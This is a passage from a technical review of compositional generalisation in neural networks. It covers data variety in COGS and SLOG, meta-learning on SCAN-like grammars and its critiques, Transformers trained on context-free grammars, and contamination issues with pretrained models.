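They do refute the broader idea that compound divergence measures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. It measures how different two sets are, but not whether the difference gives the network fewer relevant examples or more. Goodwin and colleagues had already found that CFQ splits with nearly equal divergence can differ greatly in difficulty. Together, these results suggest that compound divergence is useful for comparing splits of the same data, but that one also has to know what the network can learn about the missing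 combinations from the training set.

### What type diversity leaves unexplained

Natural additions to the COGS training data raised accuracy on modified subjects only to about 73%. Adding two artificial kinds of phrase, such as "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is a nonsense word, raised it to 92.4%. These phrases closely resemble prepositional phrases. Both consist of a noun, a linking word and another noun phrase, and in both the logical form states a relation between the two nouns. The artificial phrases have different labels, so the network still had to connect them with prepositional phrases, but this connection was easier to find than it was for adjectives or plurals. The final increase may therefore be due as much to this similarity as to the number of kinds of examples added.

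Moisio and colleagues think that more natural kinds of noun phrase, such as "the cat's owner" or "my friend Bob", would have a similar effect. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also added the phrases in only one order, so it is unclear whether relative clauses, which brought the largest gain (29 points), are especially helpful or would have brought a smaller gain if added first.

In a further experiment on SLOG, adding participial phrases, adjectives and plurals to the training data raised accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases from nearly zero to about 35%, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from zero to 1.8%. Both tests put a modified noun in the same new position, and the training data had the same variety of noun phrases for both, so variety alone cannot explain the difference.

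The output format also still mattered. In "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the logical form should have a question mark as the recipient. When the parts of the logical form followed the order of the sentence, the networks wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of cases, usually by also putting one where the jacket belonged. They did so in 18.1% of cases when the jacket came before the verb's parts. Across the 13 SLOG cases in the experiment, the changes to the format and to the variety of the data together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%.

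T5's results on SLOG suggest that the two explanations may be complementary, with a network needing both varied training data and a manageable output format. T5's pretraining data must have included nearly every common kind of English noun phrase, but T5 did well on subjects with prepositional phrases only with the simpler notation. That notation barely helped a Transformer trained from scratch. T5 is also a much larger model, which may account for some of the difference.

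## Episodes with a new grammar each time: meta-learning for compositionality

Moisio and colleagues made a single language more varied, whereas other researchers have trained networks on many different languages. In the benchmarks described so far, a word such as "jump" has the same meaning throughout training, so the network can store that meaning in its weights. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, training consists of thousands of small tasks called episodes. Each episode has its own hidden grammar, a few worked examples and some test queries. Words change meaning between episodes, so the network has to infer their meanings from the examples each time.

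### Reshuffled verbs in SCAN

*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) applied this idea to SCAN by randomly reassigning the four verbs to the four actions in every episode. In one episode "jump" might mean WALK and "run" might mean JUMP. An LSTM with an added memory received 20 commands with their translations and had to translate 20 others. After 10,000 episodes, Lake gave it only the four verbs with their usual meanings and tested it on the longer "jump" commands. It scored 99.95%, while the same network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way, scored 0.03%. A similar procedure with two extra directions gave 99.96% on "around right", but accuracy on the length split was 16.64%.

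This "jump" test is easier than the original one. Lake withheld the one assignment in which all four verbs have their usual meanings, but "jump" still means JUMP in five of the other 23. A stricter version added 20 verbs and 20 actions and never paired "jump" with JUMP in training, and the network still scored 98.71%. However, the network still saw "jump" in longer commands and JUMP in longer outputs during training, but never together. JUMP was therefore a familiar output symbol, which removes what Patel and colleagues found to be the main difficulty of the original split. Furrer and colleagues object that meta-learning needs extra training data from a family of grammars close to the target. A researcher has to know which words are interchangeable to build that family, much as the designers of the equivariant networks did.

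### How an episode works

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, sampled the rules as well as the word meanings. They called their method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Each grammar has four words that stand for colours, three function words that rearrange or repeat colours, and a fixed rule that joins everything else from left to right. For each function word, a program randomly chooses:

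- whether it takes one argument, which it follows, or two, which it stands between
- whether each argument must be a single colour word (written u) or can be any string of words (written x)
- an output pattern that refers to the arguments between two and eight times in total, such as u₁ u₂ u₁.

The table shows the grammar that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people. The network never receives the middle column.

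| Words | Hidden rule | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | RED, GREEN, BLUE, YELLOW | zup → YELLOW |
| u fep | u u u | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| u₁ blicket u₂ | u₁ u₂ u₁ | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| x₁ kiki x₂ | x₂ x₁ | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

An episode has 14 worked examples, some of which combine functions. For example, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, which shows that "kiki" applies last. "Zup" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

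Suppose the query is "zup blicket lug kiki wif fep". "Kiki" splits it into "zup blicket lug" and "wif fep". The first part gives YELLOW BLUE YELLOW and the second gives GREEN GREEN GREEN. "Kiki" puts the second part first, so the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.

The network was a small standard Transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Its input was a single sequence of the query and all the worked examples with their outputs. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with ten queries, and kept another 200 episodes for validation. During training, the network also had to reproduce the outputs of the worked examples, which taught it to look them up. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights, so the network could learn the words of a new episode only by processing the input.

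### People and networks on the same task

The human data came from the experiment with coloured circles that Lake, Linzen and Baroni described in 2019. People answered 80.7% of all queries correctly, and 72.5% of those where the correct answer was longer than any output they had studied. Lake and Baroni excluded the experiment's grammar from the training episodes, even with its words and colours relabelled. The best of their ten trained networks got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer. When they sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer outputs.

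The close match with people comes partly from the training. In 20% of cases, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer to a training query with the output of a procedure that imitates human mistakes. Half the time, the procedure translated each word into exactly one colour, and otherwise it could swap the arguments of a function. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) used the validation episodes to compare networks trained with and without these replacements. Both got about 95% right with their most probable answers. With sampled answers, the network trained with the replacements scored 83.8% and the one trained without them scored 92.6%.

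A better test is whether the network makes the same kinds of mistakes as people on the same queries. Its accuracy on the ten queries correlated with human accuracy at 0.79. However, 56.3% of its errors were one-colour-per-word translations, compared with 24.4% of people's errors. Lake and Baroni also calculated the probability that each model assigned to people's answers. The table shows the logarithms of these probabilities, and values closer to zero are better.

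| Model | Log-likelihood of the human answers |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with human-like errors | −357.2 |
| MLC with human-like errors | −358.1 |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 |
| Hand-written rules with random errors | −538.8 |
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 |

The network does no better than a symbolic program with the same assumptions about errors, so this result isn't evidence that neural networks model people better than symbolic programs do.

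It did better in a second task, where 29 people guessed the outputs of seven instructions without worked examples. Seventeen used one circle per word, kept the circles in the order of the words and gave different words different colours. A network trained on some people's guesses predicted other people's guesses better than a program that followed these three preferences, with a log-likelihood of −693.1 compared with −1,008.5. Unlike the program, the network could also learn from people who did not follow these preferences.

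### SCAN, COGS and spatial puzzles

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni kept the sentences of the original training sets and shuffled the meanings of words between episodes.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | not reported | 0% |
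| COGS, three structural cases | not reported | 0% |

The pattern arises because the shuffling swaps words only within classes such as nouns, names and certain verbs. The network therefore practises using any member of a class where another member occurs, but gets no practice with longer or differently structured sentences. For COGS, the researchers supplied the classes. They also occasionally replaced a noun phrase with a name in training, which targets generalisation from nouns to names.

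Lake and Baroni attribute the zeros to productivity, which they regard as largely separate from systematicity. This explanation fits the length split and the two cases of deeper nesting, but not modified subjects, where the test sentences are neither longer nor more deeply nested than those in training.

The method has also worked outside language. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer on puzzles about moving, rotating and recolouring shapes in a grid. The model had to combine three operations after seeing them singly and in pairs, and its accuracy averaged 86.7% over four versions of the data split. When the worked examples did not include the pairs, the average was 21.0%.

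### Three levels of evidence

High accuracy on new episodes might mean that a network infers rules and applies them. It might also mean that the new episodes closely resemble those it has practised. Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for deciding between these explanations:

1. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on a standard test set.
2. Behavioural evidence shows whether the network still applies a rule when researchers deliberately change one property of the task, such as length or the position of a function word.
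3. Grammar-level evidence would be an explicit grammar, recovered from the network's internal computations, that accounts for its answers.

They collected evidence at the first two levels. Failure at the second level can show that a network doesn't apply its rules systematically, but success would not establish how the network reached its answers, so they include the third level.

They retrained Lake and Baroni's Transformer and also trained an LSTM with a memory based on Lake's design. On the 200 standard validation episodes, the Transformer scored 95.2% and the LSTM 87.8%. But the validation grammars contain little new. If one ignores which word has which meaning, 178 of them use a combination of three function rules that also occurs in training. Another 21 combine rules from training in a new way, and only one contains a new rule.

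The queries are also mostly simple. In training, 76.5% apply at most one function, and the validation queries have almost the same distribution. Both networks got over 99% right when a query contained no function. When the outermost function joined two strings of any length, as "kiki" does, the Transformer scored 74.0% and the LSTM 48.9%.

Accuracy on some episodes is also far below the average. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports one episode where Lake and Baroni's network got only 41% of its sampled answers right. The network confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only worked example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear.

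These findings cast more doubt on the validation score than on the comparison with people, because training excluded every relabelled form of the grammar used in that comparison. They also do not show how the networks would do on harder queries.

### Longer queries and unfamiliar rules

Willkomm and colleagues varied the length of the query while keeping the correct output within the eight colours allowed in training. As the query grew from two to eight words, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. All of these lengths occur in training, though only 8% of training queries have six words or more. Accuracy still fell when they held the grammars and worked examples fixed.

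Longer queries usually involve more functions, but this cannot fully explain the Transformer's errors on them. When a query contained only eight colour words, the Transformer got 98.8% right if all the words were the same but only 64.0% if at least two were different. Its input included an example of every word, and it only had to translate the words in order.

Neither network could produce outputs of more than eight colours. Even when given the first eight colours of a longer answer, both networks ended the output there with a probability of at least 0.98. This resembles the problem with stopping on SCAN's length split. Lake and Baroni's account predicts it, since no training output had more than eight colours.

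Extra worked examples could also reduce accuracy, even though they gave the model more evidence about the grammar. The Transformer had always received 14 examples in training, and when it received 40 at test time, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 2%. The LSTM, which also had a separate memory, stayed above 80%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, changed the rule for "fep" so that it repeated a colour a different number of times. Lake and Baroni's network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, with declining accuracy, but not once or nine times, which are just outside the training range. However, when Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any four-fold rules, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times either, although its training included three-fold and five-fold rules.

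Willkomm and colleagues tested which kinds of novelty cause errors. They paired familiar arguments with output patterns that had occurred in training only with other kinds of arguments. The Transformer got 95.3% of these queries right, compared with 95.6% for familiar pairings. But accuracy was only 45% when a one-argument function word came before its argument, as in "fep dax" instead of "dax fep". The worked examples demonstrated both kinds of rule equally often. The network can therefore recombine parts of rules from training, but it has trouble with rules that have a new form, even simple ones.

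Small changes could reduce the network's accuracy even when the rules were familiar. The network handled "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" well, but Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it often failed if "dax" replaced the first "zup". Its accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only in isolation. With the worked examples in a fixed order, accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Colours are arbitrary labels here, so a network that had learnt the rules should do equally well with all of them. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 incorrectly under every assignment.

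### Chains of two rules

The strongest evidence against systematic rule use comes from chains of two functions. In this experiment by Willkomm and colleagues, f swaps the strings on either side of it, and g leaves them in order. The worked examples show both functions, alone and together. Consider the query "a f b g c f d", where a, b, c and d stand for both colour words and their colours. The examples determine the correct bracketing, (a f (b g c)) f d. Working outwards from the innermost brackets gives b c, then b c a, and finally d b c a.

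The Transformer answered none of these queries correctly. When the researchers gave it only the inner part, "a f b g c", it was right every time. When they replaced the inner part with its correct result and asked for "b c a f d", it was right 98.8% of the time. It also correctly answered every query with three f's, so neither the length nor the number of functions caused the failures. When the researchers swapped the two functions so that "g" took precedence, it got both parts right every time but only 2.6% of the full queries.

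The network answered d c b a in 80.5% of its responses, which is the answer one gets by treating g as another f. No bracketing of the query produces this order, so a different bracketing alone can't explain the answer.

The objection is stronger for the version that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers. This network also scored zero, but 90% of its responses would have been correct under some other bracketing. It evidently applied both functions but got their order wrong. These responses are still errors, because Willkomm and colleagues checked that all grammars in the family that fit the worked examples give the same answer. But a person who didn't know the family of grammars might well make the same errors.

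### Human-like behaviour or a guarantee

Lake and Baroni claim that their network achieves human-like systematicity and so answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. They accept that MLC works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, though the queries in that episode can differ from its worked examples. They expected the network to fail on kinds of rule it had not practised, so its inability to write nine colours does not contradict their claim.

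Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the 1988 argument was about what an architecture guarantees, which a test of behaviour cannot settle. They illustrate this with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store all four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why no mind has only three of them. A system that builds sentences from a, b and R gets all four by default. Their objection seems right about the original argument, and Lake and Baroni's claim to have answered it is too strong. But a guarantee is a demanding standard, and symbols alone do not meet it. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can design a symbolic system that accepts aRb and rejects bRa, although systematicity is the natural outcome of using symbols. The 2023 study shows that a standard Transformer, with no symbolic machinery, can learn to use new words in new combinations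 if its training rewards this. That is a substantial improvement on the near-zero scores on "jump", although the researchers had to design the training for this purpose.

The decline with input length and the failed chains are more damaging for Lake and Baroni, because they involve lengths and rules that the network had practised, so the condition about familiar episodes does not excuse them. Whether these failures also refute the claim of *human-like* behaviour depends on how people would do on the new queries, which nobody has tested. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people who had practised repeating a colour three and five times would have no trouble with four. That is plausible, but people also made mistakes on about a fifth of the original queries.

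Lake and Baroni suggest that children may likewise become systematic through practice, though not by solving thousands of artificial grammars. More varied practice might also repair some of the network's failures, but Willkomm and colleagues expect training on the failed chains to add only one more familiar structure. One could check this by training a network on some chains and testing it on chains of other rules.

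## Language models trained on strings from context-free grammars

Every benchmark described so far pairs each input with a correct output, such as a sequence of actions or a logical form. Researchers also generate strings with no paired outputs from a PCFG and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it, as language models do with ordinary text. The strings have no meanings, so there is no interpretation function. The network receives only the strings, but the researchers know the derivation tree behind each one, so they can check whether the network has recovered the phrases in that tree.

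These experiments test only half of Partee's definition of compositionality. A network's token predictions can show that it has recovered how the parts are combined, but the strings have no meanings for it to compute. The test strings also usually come from the same distribution as the training strings, as in SCAN's random split, so no combinations are withheld from training. The experiments are better suited to studying how a network represents structure, a subject that Vegner and colleagues thought behavioural benchmarks had neglected.

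### Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wanted grammars that a network could not learn from local patterns alone. A grammar based on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, was too easy. Its sentences average 28 tokens, and networks with about 100,000 weights could learn it. So they designed seven artificial grammars, each with seven levels of symbols. In the five hard ones, the top level contains only the start symbol, and every other level has three symbols. Each rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols from the level below, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. Six rounds of rewriting produce strings of up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens, made up of the tokens 1, 2 and 3.

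Here are some lower-level rules from one of the hard grammars, with letters replacing the original category numbers. The lists for F, B and C are complete.

- G → E F
- E → B B
- F → C B | A C A | B B C
- B → 1 2 | 3 1 1 | 3 3 1
- C → 1 1 | 3 3 | 1 2 1

One derivation is G ⇒ E F ⇒ B B C B ⇒ 1 2 3 1 1 3 3 1 2. The derivation of a complete string starts three levels above G, and complete strings in the hardest grammar have a median length of 247 tokens.

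The grammar is locally ambiguous, which means that a short stretch of tokens often fits several categories. In the string above, the sixth and seventh tokens, 3 3, are a C, and the 1 after them belongs to the next phrase. The tokens 3 3 1 could also be a B, but that would leave the final 2 by itself, and no category produces a single token. In a longer string, the 2 might start another phrase, and a parser would need to look further ahead to decide.

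Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-sized Transformers with 12 layers and 86 million weights. The networks then had to write whole strings and complete others from their first 50 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if the whole string obeyed the grammar. Most completions were correct, and Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, describe the accuracy as near-perfect. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because the hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

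Relative position encoding helped, as it did with PCFG SET. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how far each model's predicted token probabilities were from the true ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. On the hardest grammar, the original GPT-2 design, which uses absolute positions, scored 0.0046, while a version with relative positions scored 0.0004. Even a network whose attention always averaged over fixed windows of recent tokens did better than the original, scoring 0.0011.

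The networks performed poorly when their input contained errors. When each token in a prefix had a 15% chance of being replaced at random, only about 30% of the completions were correct. Including strings with errors in the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error, even when only a tenth of the training strings were altered.

### The inside algorithm

To find out whether a network parses its input, researchers need a known parsing method for comparison. The standard methods use dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. One of them, the inside algorithm, computes the probability that a given category generates a given stretch of tokens. Let M(i, j, Z) be the probability that category Z generates the tokens after position i up to position j. For rules with two parts,

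M(i, j, Z) = Σ p(Z → X Y) · M(i, k, X) · M(k, j, Y),

where the sum covers all such rules for Z and every split point k between i and j. Rules with three parts add similar terms with two split points.

For example, take the last four tokens of the string above, 3 3 1 2, and the category F. The algorithm has already stored the results for shorter stretches, including these three:

- C generates 3 3 with probability 1/3.
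- B generates 1 2 with probability 1/3.
- B generates 3 3 1 with probability 1/3.

The algorithm now tries the rule F → C B, which also has probability 1/3, with every split. Splitting after the first or third token contributes nothing, because C generates neither 3 nor 3 3 1. Splitting after the second token contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The other two rules for F need at least six tokens, so the total is 1/27. If several rules or splits had worked, the algorithm would have added their probabilities.

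The table still contains the false phrase, 3 3 1 as a B. A second pass, the outside algorithm, works from the top of the tree downwards. For each stretch and category, it computes the probability of all the tokens outside the stretch, given that the category covers it. If the nine tokens form a complete G, this probability is zero for a B covering 3 3 1, because the last token then has no place in the tree. The two passes make up the inside-outside algorithm, which gives the best possible prediction of a missing token.

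### Hidden categories and attention

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values, to predict from the last layer the hidden category above each token at every level of the tree. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the hardest grammar. DeBERTa learned to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one.

| Network | Lowest categories | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Just below the start symbol |
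|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, absolute positions | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2, relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Fixed attention | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

At most levels, probes recover far more from the trained networks than from the untrained network, which serves as a baseline. DeBERTa is weakest near the top of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this is because it can usually guess a masked token from its neighbours, so it has less need for the wider structure.

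These probes could use the whole string, because a phrase's category often cannot be determined from its first token. At the last token of a phrase, however, the vectors at that position and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the category. The last token is the earliest point at which a left-to-right parser has the whole phrase.

The attention patterns are also consistent with dynamic programming. Attention depended mostly on the distance between tokens, but when Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average for each distance, the remaining attention tended to run from the end of one phrase to the nearest ends of others. Dynamic programming requires these links. To recognise 3 3 1 2 as an F, for example, a network has to combine what it stored at the end of 3 3 with what it stored at the end of 1 2. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, although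 they do not identify a specific version of it.

The probes are good evidence that the networks recover the trees, but the conclusion about the algorithm is less certain. The network with fixed attention could not selectively attend to the ends of phrases, yet the probes could read its hidden categories just as easily. Attention to phrase ends is therefore not necessary for encoding the categories, though it may improve predictions. Average attention patterns also do not establish that the predictions depend on them.

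In another experiment, each of the three tokens stood for a set of words, and the generator picked a word from it at random. The network gave similar vectors to words from the same set. Unlike "jump" in SCAN, these words appeared in training in every position where words from their set could occur.

### How the loss divides among phrases

*Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) examines how networks learn the parts of a grammar. An inner subgrammar consists of a category and all the rules needed to expand it, such as the rules for P and W in the bell language. An outer subgrammar keeps the start symbol but only some of the rules, giving a simpler version of the whole language.

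Training minimises the average of −log Q(s), where Q(s) is the probability that the network gives to string s. This loss has two components. One is the entropy of the language, which no network can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution P,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)).

A network that predicts one token at a time computes Q(s) as a product of the tokens' probabilities, so log Q(s) is a sum over tokens, which can be grouped by phrase. For the bell language, the divergence is the sum of the contributions from the first P, the word "then" and the second P. Schulz and colleagues prove that the divergence always divides this way, and that each phrase's contribution divides further among the phrases inside it.

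Recursion multiplies the errors. Suppose that S becomes "x" with probability p and "(S and S)" with probability 1 − p. Each S then produces 2(1 − p) new ones on average. If the network predicts a phrase in the same way whatever comes before it, the divergence is

D = C / (1 − 2(1 − p)) = C / (2p − 1),

where C is a constant. This gives 1.25C for p = 0.9 and 5C for p = 0.6. The same factors give the average number of S phrases in a string, so a small error on each phrase adds up as the recursion increases.

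When Schulz and colleagues trained small Transformers, the errors on all the subgrammars fell at the same time. They contrast this with children, who master simple structures first. The loss divides into a sum over subgrammars, but this alone does not explain the result, because a sum can also fall one term at a time. Schulz and colleagues prove that learning is parallel if an improvement on one subgrammar never makes the network worse on another. They believe their networks meet this condition but have not tested it.

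Training on a subgrammar first helped only very small networks. It lowered the final loss for two-layer Transformers, despite leaving less time for the full grammar, but not for four-layer Transformers.

### Depth and length

PCFG SET's productivity test increased the length and nesting of its inputs together. Schulz and colleagues tested the two separately with a simple grammar of nested brackets. They lengthened the context either by repeating "(a)", which kept the depth constant, or by adding opening brackets, which increased it. The network's predictions stayed accurate as the context grew longer, but became less accurate as it grew deeper. Adding a complete, valid string at the start made little difference.

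The correct next-token probabilities were the same in all these contexts, so the network could predict correctly without counting the open brackets. Its errors may therefore have occurred because deeply nested contexts were unfamiliar rather than because its memory for nesting was limited.

Schulz and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-5.1 Instant, an older OpenAI model. It solved all five long arithmetic expressions with little nesting but only two of the five nested seven levels deep, even though these had fewer terms. Ten expressions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the version of the model that reasons before answering solved all ten.

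### What Transformers can express

Bruns had shown with a hand-written program that weights that handle modified subjects in COGS exist, although training rarely produced them. Schulz and colleagues leave open whether their network fails at depth for the same reason, but they conjecture that suitable weights exist even for a two-layer Transformer.

In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove what Transformers can do in principle when deciding whether a string belongs to a language. An ordinary Transformer has the same number of layers for every string. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, there are context-free languages that no such network can recognise. Jerad and colleagues therefore add looping, which repeats a block of layers more times for longer strings, and padding, which adds blank tokens whose vectors serve as working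 space.

They prove that, for a string of N tokens, a number of loops proportional to log N and padding proportional to N⁶ are enough for any context-free language. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size. The algorithm divides the derivation tree at such nodes and checks the pieces in parallel, so doubling the length of the string adds only a constant number of steps.

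The algorithm needs so much padding because it is not given the tree and has to consider every possible division. For a string of 50 tokens, N⁶ is more than 15 billion. If the grammar gives each string at most one tree, padding proportional to N³ (125,000 for 50 tokens) is enough, but the number of loops grows with (log N)² instead of log N. The proofs apply to an idealised Transformer in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. They do not show that training would find the required weights.

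Nandakumar and colleagues prove a result about next-token prediction for grammars with a fixed number of levels and no recursion. They construct a Transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels, with each attention block recovering one level of categories. They regard Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments as support for their theory, but the theorem requires all the rules for a category to have the same length, and the rules for B above differ in length.

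The size of Nandakumar and colleagues' network also grows with the number of possible tree shapes. If every phrase can have two or three parts, three rounds of rewriting already give 1,872 shapes, and Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars have six rounds. The proof therefore does not explain how a network of GPT-2's size can learn these grammars. Nandakumar and colleagues also leave open how training produces such a solution.

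### What trained recognisers achieve

Jerad and colleagues also trained small Transformers with and without the additions. The training set had a million strings of up to 50 tokens, and the test strings had up to 500. The table gives the best accuracy from five runs. The padding was proportional to N, far less than the general proofs require.

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
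|---|---|---|---|
| Some number of a's, then as many b's | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| Nested brackets of one type | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Nested brackets of two types | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Palindromes | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| True logical formulas, such as "1 or 0" | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| The same, written as "1 0 or" | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The largest improvement, eight points, was on formulas with the operator at the end, where theory predicts that looping should help. Jerad and colleagues had also proved that a looped Transformer without padding can solve this task perfectly, but the trained one scored only 75%. The trained Transformers also fell short on nested brackets, scoring 85% and 83%, although earlier work had proved that Transformers of fixed depth can recognise them with any number of bracket types.

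These gaps suggest that training limits performance more than the architecture's expressive power does, at least on strings up to ten times longer than those in training. The smaller differences between the columns are hard to interpret because each score is the best of only five runs.

### Learning from local statistics

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) studied how a network could discover a grammar. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, theirs have a fixed number of levels and two or three parts to each phrase, but the rules are random. The network has to name the category at the top of the tree, and its training strings come with the correct answers, which a language model does not receive.

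The researchers propose an algorithm that learns the rules from the bottom up:

1. It measures how strongly each pair of neighbouring tokens is correlated with each label.
2. It groups pairs with the same pattern of correlations. Pairs that come from the same category share a pattern, because the rest of the string does not depend on which of them the category produced.
3. It does the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations that come from the pairs inside them.
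4. It uses the resulting rules to find possible phrases in each string and repeats the process one level higher.

Andreas's GECA relied on a similar idea when it swapped fragments that occurred in the same contexts.

Parley and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the rules when the vocabulary is large and the correlations are known exactly. They then calculate how many training strings it takes to estimate the correlations well enough. The number is proportional to

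(2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1),

where L is the number of levels of rules, v is the number of symbols at each level, m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per category, and p₂ is the probability of choosing a two-part rule. With three levels, m₂ = v/4 and m₃ = v²/4, this grows as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary requires 32 times as much data.

The amount of data that convolutional networks needed matched this prediction. Transformers also matched the formula in an easier setting with fewer rules, where the requirement grows only as v². These matches support the conjecture that networks exploit the same statistics, but they do not show that networks carry out the same steps. The result also depends on choosing the rules at random, which leaves useful correlations in the data. Earlier work with a single fixed tree shape found that learning becomes virtually impossible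 if the rules are chosen to remove them.

### The stages of learning

In a follow-up without labels, *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained Transformers to predict only the last token of each string. The grammar had three rounds of rewriting and eight symbols at each level. During training, phrases were equally likely to have two or three parts. In the test strings, every phrase had three parts, so each string was 27 tokens long.

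Only about one training string in 8,000 has this shape, and Parley describes the test as generalisation to a practically unseen structure. That description seems too strong, because the network had processed about 268 million strings by the last checkpoint, and some 33,000 of them would have had this shape. The individual test strings were new, however, and there are more than 10¹⁶ possible strings with this shape.

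The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at values that Parley could mostly calculate from the grammar. At first, the network used only the two tokens before the missing one and could not distinguish a last phrase with two parts from one with three. This gives an expected loss of about 1.21, equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Once the network could identify the preceding phrase, it could locate the start of the last one, and the loss fell to about 0.69, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss fell further as the network learned to use higher levels of the tree. Probes could first read the hidden category needed for each stage when the network reached that stage.

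In networks with six and twelve layers, the highest of these categories became readable around the middle layer, and the remaining layers gradually improved the prediction. Parley interprets the first half as an inside pass and the second as an outside pass. Results on simpler data support this interpretation. In Parley's experiments, a three-layer network reached the best possible loss when every training string had the same tree shape, but not when the shapes varied. With a fixed shape, the network's prediction improved with each layer. However, the probes show only where the information is available, so the network might not use it exactly as the algorithm does.

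These stages seem to conflict with the parallel learning that Schulz and colleagues observed, but the experiments used different measures. Parley tracked how the network predicted a single token as it learned successive levels of one tree. Schulz and colleagues averaged the error over every token of each type of phrase, which could hide such stages. Tracking both measures in one network, trained to predict every token, would show whether the results are compatible.

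## Testing pretrained language models

A network that starts from random weights has processed only the sentences in its training set, so a withheld combination is new to it. A language model pretrained on much of the web has already processed "jump" in many longer phrases, so leaving those phrases out of the fine-tuning data does not make them new. The same is true of constructions such as the modified subjects in COGS. SCAN, COGS and CFQ are also freely available online with their answers, so the pretraining data may include the test items.

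It is hard to check how much of this has happened. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, note that many developers do not release their pretraining data, and that released data is too large to search for much beyond exact matches. They therefore tested whether a model that has been shown the parts of a question can handle the whole, rather than whether it can understand expressions it has never seen. For example, one question might ask for the spouse of someone's child, and another for a person who is both one woman's spouse and another's parent. These supply the parts for a question that combines the two relations.

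The models had to translate such questions into database queries. Their F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.45 when the examples included large parts of the test questions, 0.26 when the parts were smaller and 0.09 when they were smallest. Even when the input supplied every part needed, no model scored above 0.57 on the easiest of the three datasets. Pretraining evidently does not make every test of this kind easy, but it makes high scores harder to interpret.

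### Replacing familiar words with new ones

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining greatly improves accuracy on SCAN and COGS. With his settings, T5-base scores 83% on the COGS generalisation set. But T5's pretraining text contains about a trillion tokens, and "hedgehog" must appear there as an object many times, although the COGS training set uses it only as a subject.

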